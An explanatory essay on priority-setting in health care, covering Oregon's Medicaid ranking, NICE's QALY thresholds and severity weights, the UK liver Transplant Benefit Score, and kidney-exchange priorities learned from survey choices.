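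Most of the objections concerned comparisons between large and small benefits. As Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report, surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, landed in about the same part of the list as caps for damaged teeth. Invented round numbers show how this can happen:

| | Tooth cap | Appendectomy |
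|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 | $6,000 |
| Gain in quality | 0.08 | 1 |
| Years of benefit | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs gained | 0.32 | 48 |
| Cost per QALY | $125 | $125 |

For $6,000, the state can cap 150 teeth or save one person with appendicitis. Either choice produces 48 QALYs. If the price of a cap falls by a dollar, capping teeth ranks above treating appendicitis.

The commissioners, both doctors and lay members, found the results unacceptable and never sent the list to the legislature. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, give another example of a treatment that ranked too high, correcting teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking. Cheap, effective treatments like this ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

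### Bad data, or a formula that people reject

Some experts blamed the numbers that went into the formula. The commission had rounded each cost to the midpoint of one of 14 ranges. More than a third of the survey responses were inconsistent, and the clinicians' estimates sometimes conflicted with published studies.

Rating scales also seem to exaggerate minor problems. On the Californian scale that Oregon adapted for its survey, wearing glasses lowers quality of life by 0.101, so sparing ten people the need for glasses for a year would be worth slightly more than a year of healthy life. Baron and Ubel describe a study in which people rated a pea-sized cyst on the hand, painful about once a month, at 92 out of 100, which makes it 8% as bad as death. If the tooth cap in the table improves quality of life by 0.008 rather than 0.08, its cost per QALY rises from $125 to $1,250, and it ranks far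 below the appendectomy.

David Hadorn, whose system for classifying health states the commission had considered using, argued that better data would not have made the list acceptable. He based this on the rule of rescue, the wish to give people whose lives are in danger more priority than cost-effectiveness would justify. A cost-per-QALY formula does not account for this wish, and accurate data only change how many small benefits it takes to outweigh one life. With the corrected gain of 0.008, a cap costing $4 would again tie with the appendectomy. Hadorn therefore expected readers of any such list to want the expensive lifesaving treatments moved up.

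Others replied that analysts could keep the formula and change the utilities. Someone might rate a condition at 0.5, halfway between death and normal health, and still prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it. Those 100 cures are worth at most 25 lives, so for allocation the condition should score at least 0.75. The formula then reflects the rule of rescue, but the score no longer measures how bad the condition is for the person who has it.

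Baron and Ubel also suggest that people look at benefits and neglect costs when they read a finished list. In an earlier experiment on road safety, people usually chose a programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million over one that saved 30 for $12 million. Yet when similar people were asked how many lives the expensive programme must save to be equally attractive, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the cheaper one was better. To test this on health care, Baron and Ubel had 70 people rate 16 treatments after seeing the costs, ranked the treatments by each person's own ratings, and asked whether anything was out of place. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up.

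Those tendencies were weak, with average correlations of about 0.1, so neglect of cost probably explains only a small part of what happened in Oregon. In another of their experiments, people wanted fewer changes if they had first considered whether each benefit was more or less than half as good as preventing a death, which supports the complaint about distorted ratings. The person trade-offs described earlier support Hadorn's explanation, because respondents wanted many more minor cures per life saved than their own utilities implied. Both explanations are probably right, but better measurement can correct only the distorted ratings.

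### Moving treatments by hand

The commission dropped the formula. It sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories by group consensus, after community meetings where about two-thirds of attendees worked in health care. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and bring full recovery (OTA's example is appendectomy) came first, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked pairs by net benefit, without dividing by cost. They then reviewed the whole list and moved pairs that still looked out of place.

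Staff thought this last step had moved about a quarter of the pairs. OTA compared the list before and after and found that 53% had moved at least 25 lines and 24% at least 100. The legislature agreed to fund lines 1 to 587, and the commissioners' adjustments had moved 30 pairs into that range and 30 out of it. OTA concluded that the category rankings and the final review mattered most, while net benefit, the only part that used the survey, had surprisingly little effect. Oregon's list therefore mainly reflected the judgement of 11 commissioners.

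### The refusal of 1992

Oregon needed federal permission because the federal government pays part of the cost of Medicaid. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, withheld it. The Americans with Disabilities Act had taken effect the month before, and his department found that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than anyone else's. According to the department's analysis, which Terdal also reproduces, people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. In its own report, the commission had noted that people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than others did.

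Oregon's lawyers argued that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. The department pointed to the state's own test, which replaced all the survey values with a constant 0.5. In that test, more than 120 services, roughly one in six, moved at least 30 places, more than 50 moved at least 50, and one moved 161. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could fairly say that the survey had little effect on the list as a whole, but it still mattered to patients whose treatment was near the funding line.

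The department also objected to choices unrelated to the survey. Liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis were ranked at line 690 and not funded, while transplants for other cirrhosis were ranked at line 366 and funded. The department saw no medical reason for the difference and treated alcoholism as a disability. It also told the commissioners not to move treatments by hand based on "quality of life" or "ability to function", since both favour people without disabilities.

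Oregon stopped using the survey. The department had said that the state could use many factors, including cost, as long as it took no account of disability. DiPrete and Coffman recall a narrower position, under which the state could safely use only cost and whether a treatment prevents death. They write that without most outcome measures, the commissioners relied more on their own judgement, and in doing so brought back many of the values the public had expressed in the survey and at meetings. Wilson (2026), in *Notice of Intent*, dates the first federal authorisation of the list to 1994.

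In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, though not to cost per QALY. It gave each of nine categories of care a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. It multiplied that weight by the sum of five scores (such as effects on healthy life years and suffering), by the treatment's effectiveness and by how often patients need medical services for the condition. It used cost only to break ties. The State of Oregon puts appendectomy in a category with a weight of 40 and treatment of diaper rash in one with a weight of 5, so appendectomy would score eight times as high if the other factors were equal. This formula makes it hard for a trivial treatment to tie with a lifesaving one. But the commissioners chose the weights, and someone who disagrees with the 40 has no survey or calculation to check it against.

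### Extending the life of a disabled person

The disability objection applies even if the survey is run carefully. Suppose a heart operation and a spinal operation each cost $100,000, and each gives a dying patient 20 more years. Heart patients recover fully and gain 20 QALYs, at $5,000 per QALY. Spinal patients will use a wheelchair, for which Oregon deducts 0.373 from each year, so they gain 20 × 0.627 = 12.5 QALYs, at about $8,000 per QALY. If the state can only fund treatments that cost up to $6,000 per QALY, it pays for the heart operation and lets the spinal patients die.

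If wheelchair users rate their own lives at 0.9 and the state uses that score, the spinal operation yields 18 QALYs at about $5,600 each and is funded. But it still ranks below the heart operation, as it would with any score below 1, no matter who supplied it. A slightly smaller budget would therefore exclude it again.

One reply is to count every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses the value of medicines, reports a measure that does this, called the equal value of life years gained, alongside QALYs. In the measure's simplest form, both operations above score 20. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway are still weighted by quality. This approach resembles the answers about paraplegia in the Midwestern interviews.

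The equal-value measure ignores quality of life during the added years. For example, two drugs might each add five years to the same patients' lives. On the first they would be bedridden, which Oregon's survey would score at 0.44, and on the second they would have a quality of life of 0.9. They would gain 2.2 QALYs from the first drug and 4.5 from the second, but five equal-value years from either. An insurer using only the equal-value measure has no reason to pay more for the better drug, although nearly every patient, disabled or not, would choose it.

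American law limits the use of QALYs but doesn't ban it entirely. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal programme for older people and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. A 2024 regulation under the Rehabilitation Act forbids federally funded health programmes from using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability, where this would give disabled people less access to care. The regulation still allows measures of quality of life that don't affect the value placed on staying alive. In Oregon, a legislative committee backed a bill in 2024 to ban the use of QALYs in ranking services.

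Oregon's list is also about to lose its original purpose, for a different legal reason. The 2026 list has 641 lines, and the state funds 470 of them. The federal government is withdrawing Oregon's exemption from ordinary Medicaid rules on which services a state must cover. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) reports that federal officials confirmed in January that the state can no longer refuse a treatment because of its rank. Under the draft plan that Wilson presents, the list will only guide decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary from 1 January 2027. The state expects the extra services to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%.

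### England's severity weights

NICE has kept the QALY as its measure of benefit. It divides a medicine's extra cost by the QALYs it adds, compared with current treatment, and sets the result against a threshold. Since 2022 it has also multiplied the QALYs gained by patients with severe illnesses, replacing an older rule that favoured treatments at the end of life. Severity here means how much future health a patient stands to lose, and NICE measures it in two ways:

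absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the disease − QALYs expected with the disease under current treatment

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the disease

NICE discounts future QALYs, so distant years count for less, and it uses whichever measure gives the higher multiplier.

| Multiplier | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 12 QALYs | under 85% |
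| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 95% or more |

In an invented example, with all figures discounted, an older patient would expect ten QALYs without her cancer. On current treatment she will live two years at a quality of 0.2, or 0.4 QALYs. Her absolute shortfall of 9.6 QALYs is too small for extra weight, but her proportional shortfall is 9.6/10 = 96%, so the multiplier is 1.7. A new medicine would add three years at the same quality, or 0.6 QALYs, for an extra £30,000, which is £50,000 per QALY before weighting. With the multiplier, the gain counts as 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02 QALYs, and the cost per QALY falls to about £29,400. If current treatment gave her 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.4, her proportional shortfall would be 94%, the multiplier 1.2 and the cost about £41,700 per QALY. A small difference in the QALYs forecast on current treatment can therefore determine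 whether the NHS buys the medicine.

NICE needs both measures because each favours a different age group. A young adult who would expect 24 QALYs without her illness but has only five left has lost 79%, which is too little to qualify for extra weight on the proportional measure. Her absolute shortfall of 19 QALYs, however, qualifies for a weight of 1.7. The older patient could not reach the 18-QALY threshold for that weight, because she would have expected only ten QALYs without her illness.

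Other countries use one measure of severity and adjust the price they will pay per QALY instead of adjusting the QALYs. The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall and raises its limit from €20,000 to €50,000 and then €80,000 per QALY as severity rises. Norway uses absolute shortfall and informally pays up to three times its basic limit.

### The weights that the public would choose

Hayes, Radu and colleagues at the Office of Health Economics, a London research organisation, note in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (2024) that NICE has said little about where its cut-offs and multipliers came from. They asked 990 members of an online panel to set their own. Respondents first marked the share of future health a 40-year-old would have to lose to count as severely ill. The average cut-off was 48% for "severe" and 64% for "very severe",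 compared with NICE's 85% and 95%.

Respondents then answered person trade-off questions comparing a mildly ill group, which had lost 20% of its future health, with a group that had lost more. Treatment would give every patient the same small gain. If respondents valued treating 150 mildly ill patients the same as treating 100 sicker ones, the sicker group's weight was 1.5.

| Share of future health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE multiplier for that proportional shortfall |
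|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

Going by the median, the public and NICE nearly agree about the very sickest patients but disagree about those who have lost between half and 85% of their future health. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the dip at 95% may reflect doubt that a small gain does much for someone so ill.

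The pharmaceutical industry's trade association paid for the study, and its members would gain if NICE gave extra weight to more illnesses. The weights also depend on the order of the questions. In a pilot that began with mild differences, many people reached the upper limit of the scale at moderate severity, so the final survey began with the sickest group. Hayes and colleagues think this order made their weights conservative. The survey left out discounting, which was too hard to explain, so its absolute cut-offs can't be compared with NICE's.

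These weights are also difficult to apply in policy because they come from comparing two groups of patients who both want treatment. If NICE used them without changing its threshold, medicines for most serious illnesses would pass at higher prices, and the NHS would have to take the money from other patients' care. The comparisons left those other patients out. In the same survey, 65% agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible regardless of who receives it, while 60% thought the NHS should be willing to spend more on the severely ill.

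### Counting a whole life

Severity weights are one application of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. NICE judges how badly off patients are only by the future health they stand to lose. Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim (2014), in *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, define the worst off as those who will have had the fewest QALYs by the time they die.

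In one study, Norwegian medical and dental students compared a gain of ten QALYs for people who would otherwise have 70 in their lifetime with a gain for people who would have fewer. If a student thought *x* QALYs for the worse-off group were as important as ten for the better-off group, the worse-off group's weight was 10/*x*. The median weight was 3.3 for people with ten lifetime QALYs, 2.5 for those with 25, 1.7 for those with 40 and 1.3 for those with 55. At a weight of 3.3, three QALYs for someone who would die in childhood count for about as much as ten for someone who would reach old age.

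The two versions can weight the same patient very differently. The older woman with cancer gets NICE's top multiplier of 1.7, but if she has already had 60 healthy years, her lifetime weight would be between 1 and 1.3. A 20-year-old with the same prognosis would also get 1.7 from NICE, but at least 2.5 under the lifetime version.

Ottersen and colleagues had a small sample of 96 students, 66 of whom met the conditions for the main analysis. The students disagreed about the order of priority. In the trade-offs, 64% gave steadily more weight to people with less lifetime health. When they ranked the groups, 52% did so, and 20% put people with 25 lifetime QALYs first, ahead of those with ten.

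### What NICE's committees have decided

Analysts can estimate weights from NICE's past decisions instead of asking people for them. In *The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, Dakin and colleagues (2015) fitted a model of yes-or-no choices to the decisions NICE had published by the end of 2011. The model included the clinical evidence, the cost per QALY and the characteristics of the disease and the patients. Cost per QALY alone predicted 82% of the decisions correctly, and few other factors had a statistically significant effect.

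NICE's official range at the time was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine below £20,000 qualified, one inside the range needed other points in its favour, and one above £30,000 was not cost-effective. The committees were more generous than this rule, since in Dakin and colleagues' most accurate model the chance of rejection was 25% at £27,000, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000.

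This could mean that the committees valued a QALY more highly than the official range implied. Dakin and colleagues also allow that members may have weighed considerations that are hard to quantify, and the model doesn't separate these two explanations. The results are therefore good evidence that committees cared about QALYs, but poor evidence that nothing else mattered to them. The decisions also predate the severity weights by a decade. Repeating the analysis today would be harder because NICE now recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, so there are few refusals to study.

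### The threshold and value set in 2026

In April 2026 the standard range rose to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026). The government decided on this increase, which was the first. NICE's chief executive said that elected ministers should decide how much to spend on health, and that the new range was meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. NICE expects the change to allow three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* also gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold themselves, despite consultation respondents' concerns about political interference.

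NICE also uses a higher threshold for very rare diseases, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because medicines for so few patients are hard to develop and test. The top of that range is about ten times the usual threshold. The highest severity multiplier is 1.7, so rarity can count for far more than severity.

The quality scores are changing too, since NICE is adopting the new UK value set. It appears to give higher scores to many states of ill health, which can lower the severity weights. Suppose the older patient's health state moves from 0.2 to 0.3, while her expectation without cancer stays at ten QALYs. The medicine's three extra years would be worth 0.9 QALYs instead of 0.6, so its unweighted cost would fall from £50,000 to about £33,300 per QALY. But her two years on current treatment would be worth 0.6 QALYs, so her shortfall would drop from 96% to 94% and her multiplier from 1.7 to 1.2.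 The weighted cost would fall only from about £29,400 to £27,800 per QALY.

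## Liver transplants in the United Kingdom: ranking patients by predicted years gained

Most donated livers can save only one person, unlike a medicine that a health service can fund for everyone who needs it. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, has offered many donated livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live over the next five years with that particular liver than without a transplant. Like the QALY, it is an aggregate metric, but it leaves out quality of life, so a day of exhaustion counts as much as a day in good health.

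The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered for the scheme. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, to keep deaths on the waiting list low. Ranking by utility favours those who will live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit is based on the difference between survival with and without a transplant, so it favours people who would soon die without one and do well with one. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* that the United States ranks liver patients by need. When British planners compared the three goals in a simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life years, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. The life-year result was to be expected, because ranking by benefit orders patients by life years gained.

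### How the score works

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models, both built from the records of past patients. The first predicts survival on the waiting list, and the second predicts survival after a transplant. Each gives a curve showing the chance that the patient is still alive after *t* days. If S₁(*t*) is the curve without a transplant and S₂(*t*) the curve with the liver on offer, then

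score = ∫₀ᵀ S₂(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀ᵀ S₁(*t*) d*t*, where *T* is five years

The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average time patients would live during those years. If half of a group died immediately and the other half survived the full period, the area would be 2.5 years. The score is therefore the area between the two curves, in days, and can't exceed about 1,826.

The models are Cox regressions, a standard method in medical statistics, in which

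S(*t*) = S₀(*t*)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ)

S₀ is the survival curve for a reference patient, and each x is a characteristic of the patient or donor. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, someone with twice the risk of dying at any given moment has a 0.8² = 64% chance. The coefficients b measure how strongly each characteristic predicts death, not how much anyone thinks it should count, though they resemble the weights in a discrete choice model. The value judgements are in the first formula, which counts every day before *T* equally and every day after it as zero.

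*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports 21 inputs for the patient and seven for the donor. They include the patient's age and recent test results, and the donor's age, blood group and medical conditions. Because the score uses donor data, a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

Many patients get a liver without competing on the score. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* lists several groups who come first, beginning with people who will soon die without a transplant. Royal Free London reports that critically ill patients whose chronic liver disease has suddenly worsened now have national priority as well. The scheme covers only livers from donors declared dead after their brain stopped working. When donors are declared dead because their heart has stopped, doctors at a nearby transplant centre choose who gets the liver. These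 livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

A lottery divides the remaining livers between two groups of adults. About 90% go to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by the score. The other 10% go to people with "variant syndromes", conditions that make life hard but are less likely to kill soon. Their ranking depends partly on waiting time.

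### Five years or a lifetime

In this invented example, a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old are both suitable for the same liver.

| | 25-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without → with transplant | 4.2 → 4.5 | 2.2 → 4.5 |
| Gain within five years | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Remaining years of life, without → with transplant | 10 → 35 | 3 → 13 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 25 | 10 |

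The score ranks the 60-year-old first, with a predicted gain of 2.3 years against 0.3 for the 25-year-old. Over a lifetime the 25-year-old gains more, 25 years against 10, but the score ignores 24.7 of her 25 years because they fall outside the five-year window. The two measures would disagree even if every forecast in the table were exactly right, because the order depends on a value judgement about whether years of life after the fifth should count.

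The developers seem to have made this choice for practical reasons. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected that the cap would underestimate what younger people stood to gain. More data would now allow a longer window, but somebody would still have to decide its length.

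There is a reasonable case for counting years gained over a short window. The lifetime gain of 25 years compares a transplant today with no transplant ever, but the 25-year-old might get a different liver next year and keep most of those years. The 60-year-old might be dead by then. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) notes that treating the sickest first relies on the same assumption, that less urgent patients can wait. That assumption fails if another older patient has a higher score each time a liver becomes available, and the 25-year-old's turn comes only when she is close to death.

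A somewhat longer window wouldn't necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had a transplant with patients who didn't, over a longer period. The average gain was 4.9 years at ages 18–29, 6.4 at 30–49, 6.3 at 50–69 and 3.7 at 70 and over. These averages also have a cut-off, so they still leave out the distant years that make a young person's lifetime gain so large.

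### Older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers modelled the score for 1,808 people assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, using real blood results and ages but synthetic data for the other inputs. They found the same pattern as in the invented example.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
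| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Both age groups had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the UK's older measure of severity, which uses a few blood markers. Yet for some older people, a UKELD score below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list, could be enough to make an offer likely, while many younger people needed a score above 60.

The middle row shows the effect of the five-year window. Almost everyone does well in the first five years after a transplant, so the second model gives young and old nearly the same figure, around 4.3 years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that survival after transplant hardly affects the ranking and that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had promoted it as an improvement on ranking by need. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a similar calculator,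 in which a measure of urgency was by far the most important predictor of benefit.

The top row may also contain forecasting errors. The model predicts that, without a transplant, the younger group would live more than three times as long as the older group, even though their disease is equally severe. The researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make such predictions inaccurate. Better data could correct the part of the age gap caused by these errors, but not the part caused by ignoring everything after five years.

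Younger people's waits have grown. According to BBC figures reported in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, people aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60, and the gap later exceeded 200 days. The score isn't the only possible cause. The adult waiting list grew by 50% between 2019/20 and August 2023, according to the British Liver Trust (2023), and people low in any ranking wait longer when livers are scarcer.

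Narayanan and colleagues also recount a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She learned by accident that the score existed. She found that her doctors barely understood it and could neither override it nor appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually worked out how age affected her chances by using a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built. In the same investigation, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh results suggest that this is an overstatement, but a young patient may have to become dangerously ill before scoring high enough.

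The change also moved livers from younger to older patients and made death rates on the waiting list equal across age groups, which many people would call fair. This is an improvement if everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying there, but equal death rates are the wrong target if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, because a patient who dies at 25 loses more years than one who dies at 60.

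### A model that predicted longer survival with cancer

People with liver cancer made up 18% of adults who joined the non-emergency list between 2017 and 2025. The score disadvantaged them mainly because of how it predicted survival. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported that the waiting-list model expected patients with cancer to live longer than otherwise identical patients without it. A longer predicted life without a transplant means a lower score. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through it.

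Narayanan and colleagues attribute the result to separate regressions for patients with and without cancer. The two groups came from different data sources, and the cancer patients may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set of coefficients could look sensible on its own, so the fault appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both regressions.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad's group argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower average score for cancer patients, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to one person's record, with everything else the same, should lengthen that person's predicted life.

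NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022, partly to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it also set the coefficient for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although that factor had been statistically significant. A committee can therefore override a statistical estimate, much as Oregon's commissioners moved treatments by hand, but patients never see the coefficient it changes.

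### Deaths on the waiting list before and after

In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant said it expected the scheme to increase the life years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The best evidence for a reduction in deaths is in its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, which follows adults on the non-emergency list for a year after they joined.

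| Year of joining the list | Had a transplant | Died or left the list because their condition worsened | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

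In the three years before the scheme, 307 of 2,808 patients (10.9%) died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Between March 2018 and September 2024, 534 of 6,238 (8.6%) did, about 150 fewer than at the old rate. Since 2021, fewer patients have died or become too ill than before the scheme, even though fewer had a transplant within a year. This is what one would expect if livers were going to the patients in most danger. Survival in the first year after a transplant didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that choosing these patients wasted livers.

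Some of the improvement may only be a delay in patients dying or becoming too ill. Before the scheme, 12% to 14% of patients died or became too ill within two years of joining the list. The figure fell to 9% for those who joined in 2018/19 and 2019/20, then rose to 14% in the first pandemic year and has since been between 11% and 13%. There was also no comparison group. The UK began sharing livers nationally on the day it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit came from sharing, which let very ill patients receive livers in regions that had been short of donors' organs.

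A fall in deaths doesn't prove the first claim, about life years. The deaths of the 25-year-old and the 60-year-old count equally in the total, so a scheme could save more people but fewer years of life.

### What patients, the public and professionals want

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) is a joint response by seven patient organisations to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. The organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to explain the calculation openly, to review how it treats age, and to count patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient waited more than three years before receiving a liver at 39, and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. Others described thoughts of suicide, or an itch that made sleep nearly impossible.

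Counting quality of life could change the ranking even if the five-year window stayed. Suppose the 25-year-old in the earlier example has a quality score of 0.2 while waiting and the 60-year-old has 0.5, and both would have 0.8 after a transplant. The younger patient would gain 4.5 × 0.8 − 4.2 × 0.2 = 2.76 QALYs and the older one 4.5 × 0.8 − 2.2 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the younger would come first. Designers would then have to choose whether to base the quality scores on patients' own ratings or a public value set. They would also face the disability objection raised against QALYs in Oregon.

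The wider public's preferences are less clear. In an Australian study of donor kidneys that Bunnik reviews, members of the public mostly ranked principles of equity highest, such as priority for the sickest and for those who had waited longest. Professionals mostly preferred utility, for example giving the better organs to young people or to those with the best predicted survival. Going by these results, the public would object that the liver score ignores waiting time for most patients, and professionals that it gives so little credit for long survival.

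Other studies in the same review found different preferences. German patients and their representatives gave priority to people who would live longer and, especially, live well after a transplant. The public in a British study thought saving the most lives was more important than treating the sickest first. Members of German focus groups couldn't choose between urgency and success. Bunnik concludes that there is no single public preference, and little evidence that the public and professionals weigh equity and utility differently in general.

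Even a clear public preference might be a poor guide. Surveys consistently find that people want to give lower priority to patients whose behaviour contributed to their illness. Trivedi said that patients found the liver score especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older people more often have disease linked to drinking. Bunnik rejects blame as a criterion because addiction is a treatable illness largely beyond a patient's control. She recommends that policymakers state how much weight they give to equity and to efficiency, then monitor who gets organs.

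In a survey published in 2023, laypeople appeared to support using AI to allocate livers, though the researchers said this still needed confirmation. Public acceptance of AI doesn't settle these questions either, because someone can accept ranking by software and still object to a five-year cut-off.

### The review of 2025

Narayanan and colleagues propose reducing the age gap by collecting more data, requiring recipients' ages to match a distribution that society considers fair, or removing age from the models. They dislike the last option because removing a sensitive input often fails to fix unfair results. Removing age would probably narrow the gap in this case, since the two age groups in Edinburgh had the same disease severity, but it would also discard information about who is likely to die soon.

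The official review went further and proposed changing the goal to ranking patients by need, according to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's reply to the review's draft report of September 2025. The new score would use clinical factors beyond UKELD and measures of quality of life, although the review accepted that validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients were lacking. The calculation would no longer use unadjusted age. Patients would get a right of appeal and a tool for calculating their own priority, and those with certain diagnoses, including cancers, would get standard extra points.

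Such a score would treat equally ill people of different ages more alike. It would still not count the decades a young recipient might gain, which was the patient group's complaint in 2015. If Narayanan and colleagues are right that the present score already mostly measures need, the change would make the score only slightly worse at predicting benefit.

PSC Support welcomed the proposals but worried about delay, because earlier agreed changes to the scheme had been held up for more than five years. Until the new system has been shown to be fair, it wants doctors to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because that discretion has helped some patients who rank low on the score. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) has since reported that its statisticians are helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review.

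## Kidney exchange: learning priorities from pairwise choices

The designers of the British liver score chose what to maximise and then forecast it from patient records. For kidney exchange, researchers have tried learning priorities from the public instead. They ask people to choose between pairs of invented patients, fit a model to the choices, and use the model to set priorities. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) carried out each step, from the survey to a matching algorithm, and tested the algorithm in simulation. Later studies, most by members of the same team, have examined whether people hold the kind of preferences the method assumes.

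### Why a kidney exchange has to break ties

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Three or four pairs can also swap in a loop. Exchanges seldom allow longer loops, because all the operations must take place at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney.

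Each pair can join only one swap, and a large pool contains too many combinations to check by hand. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands therefore use software to find the best set of swaps. The simplest goal is to arrange as many transplants as possible. With that goal, if a pair could join either a three-pair loop or a two-pair swap, and no other pairs are involved, the software picks the three-pair loop regardless of who the patients are.

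Maximizing the number of transplants doesn't always determine which patients receive kidneys. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so two transplants take place either way and one type B patient goes without. If the software has no further instructions, details of its search method determine which type B patient gets a kidney. Most real exchanges give some transplants more weight than others. A committee sets those weights, often by a process that Freedman and colleagues call opaque and ad hoc.

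### Eight patients and 28 questions

Freedman and colleagues recruited their respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Age was the most popular, with 80 people for and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Aspects of health that people are thought to control, such as diet and drug use, came second (53 to 5), followed by other aspects of health (44 to 9) and dependents (18 to 5).

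The researchers kept the top three and gave each attribute two values:

- The patient is 30 or 70 years old.
- Before diagnosis, the patient had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day.
- The patient has no other major health problems, or has skin cancer in remission.

These values combine into eight patient profiles, which make 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people each chose who should get the only kidney in all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices. They took about seven minutes on average.

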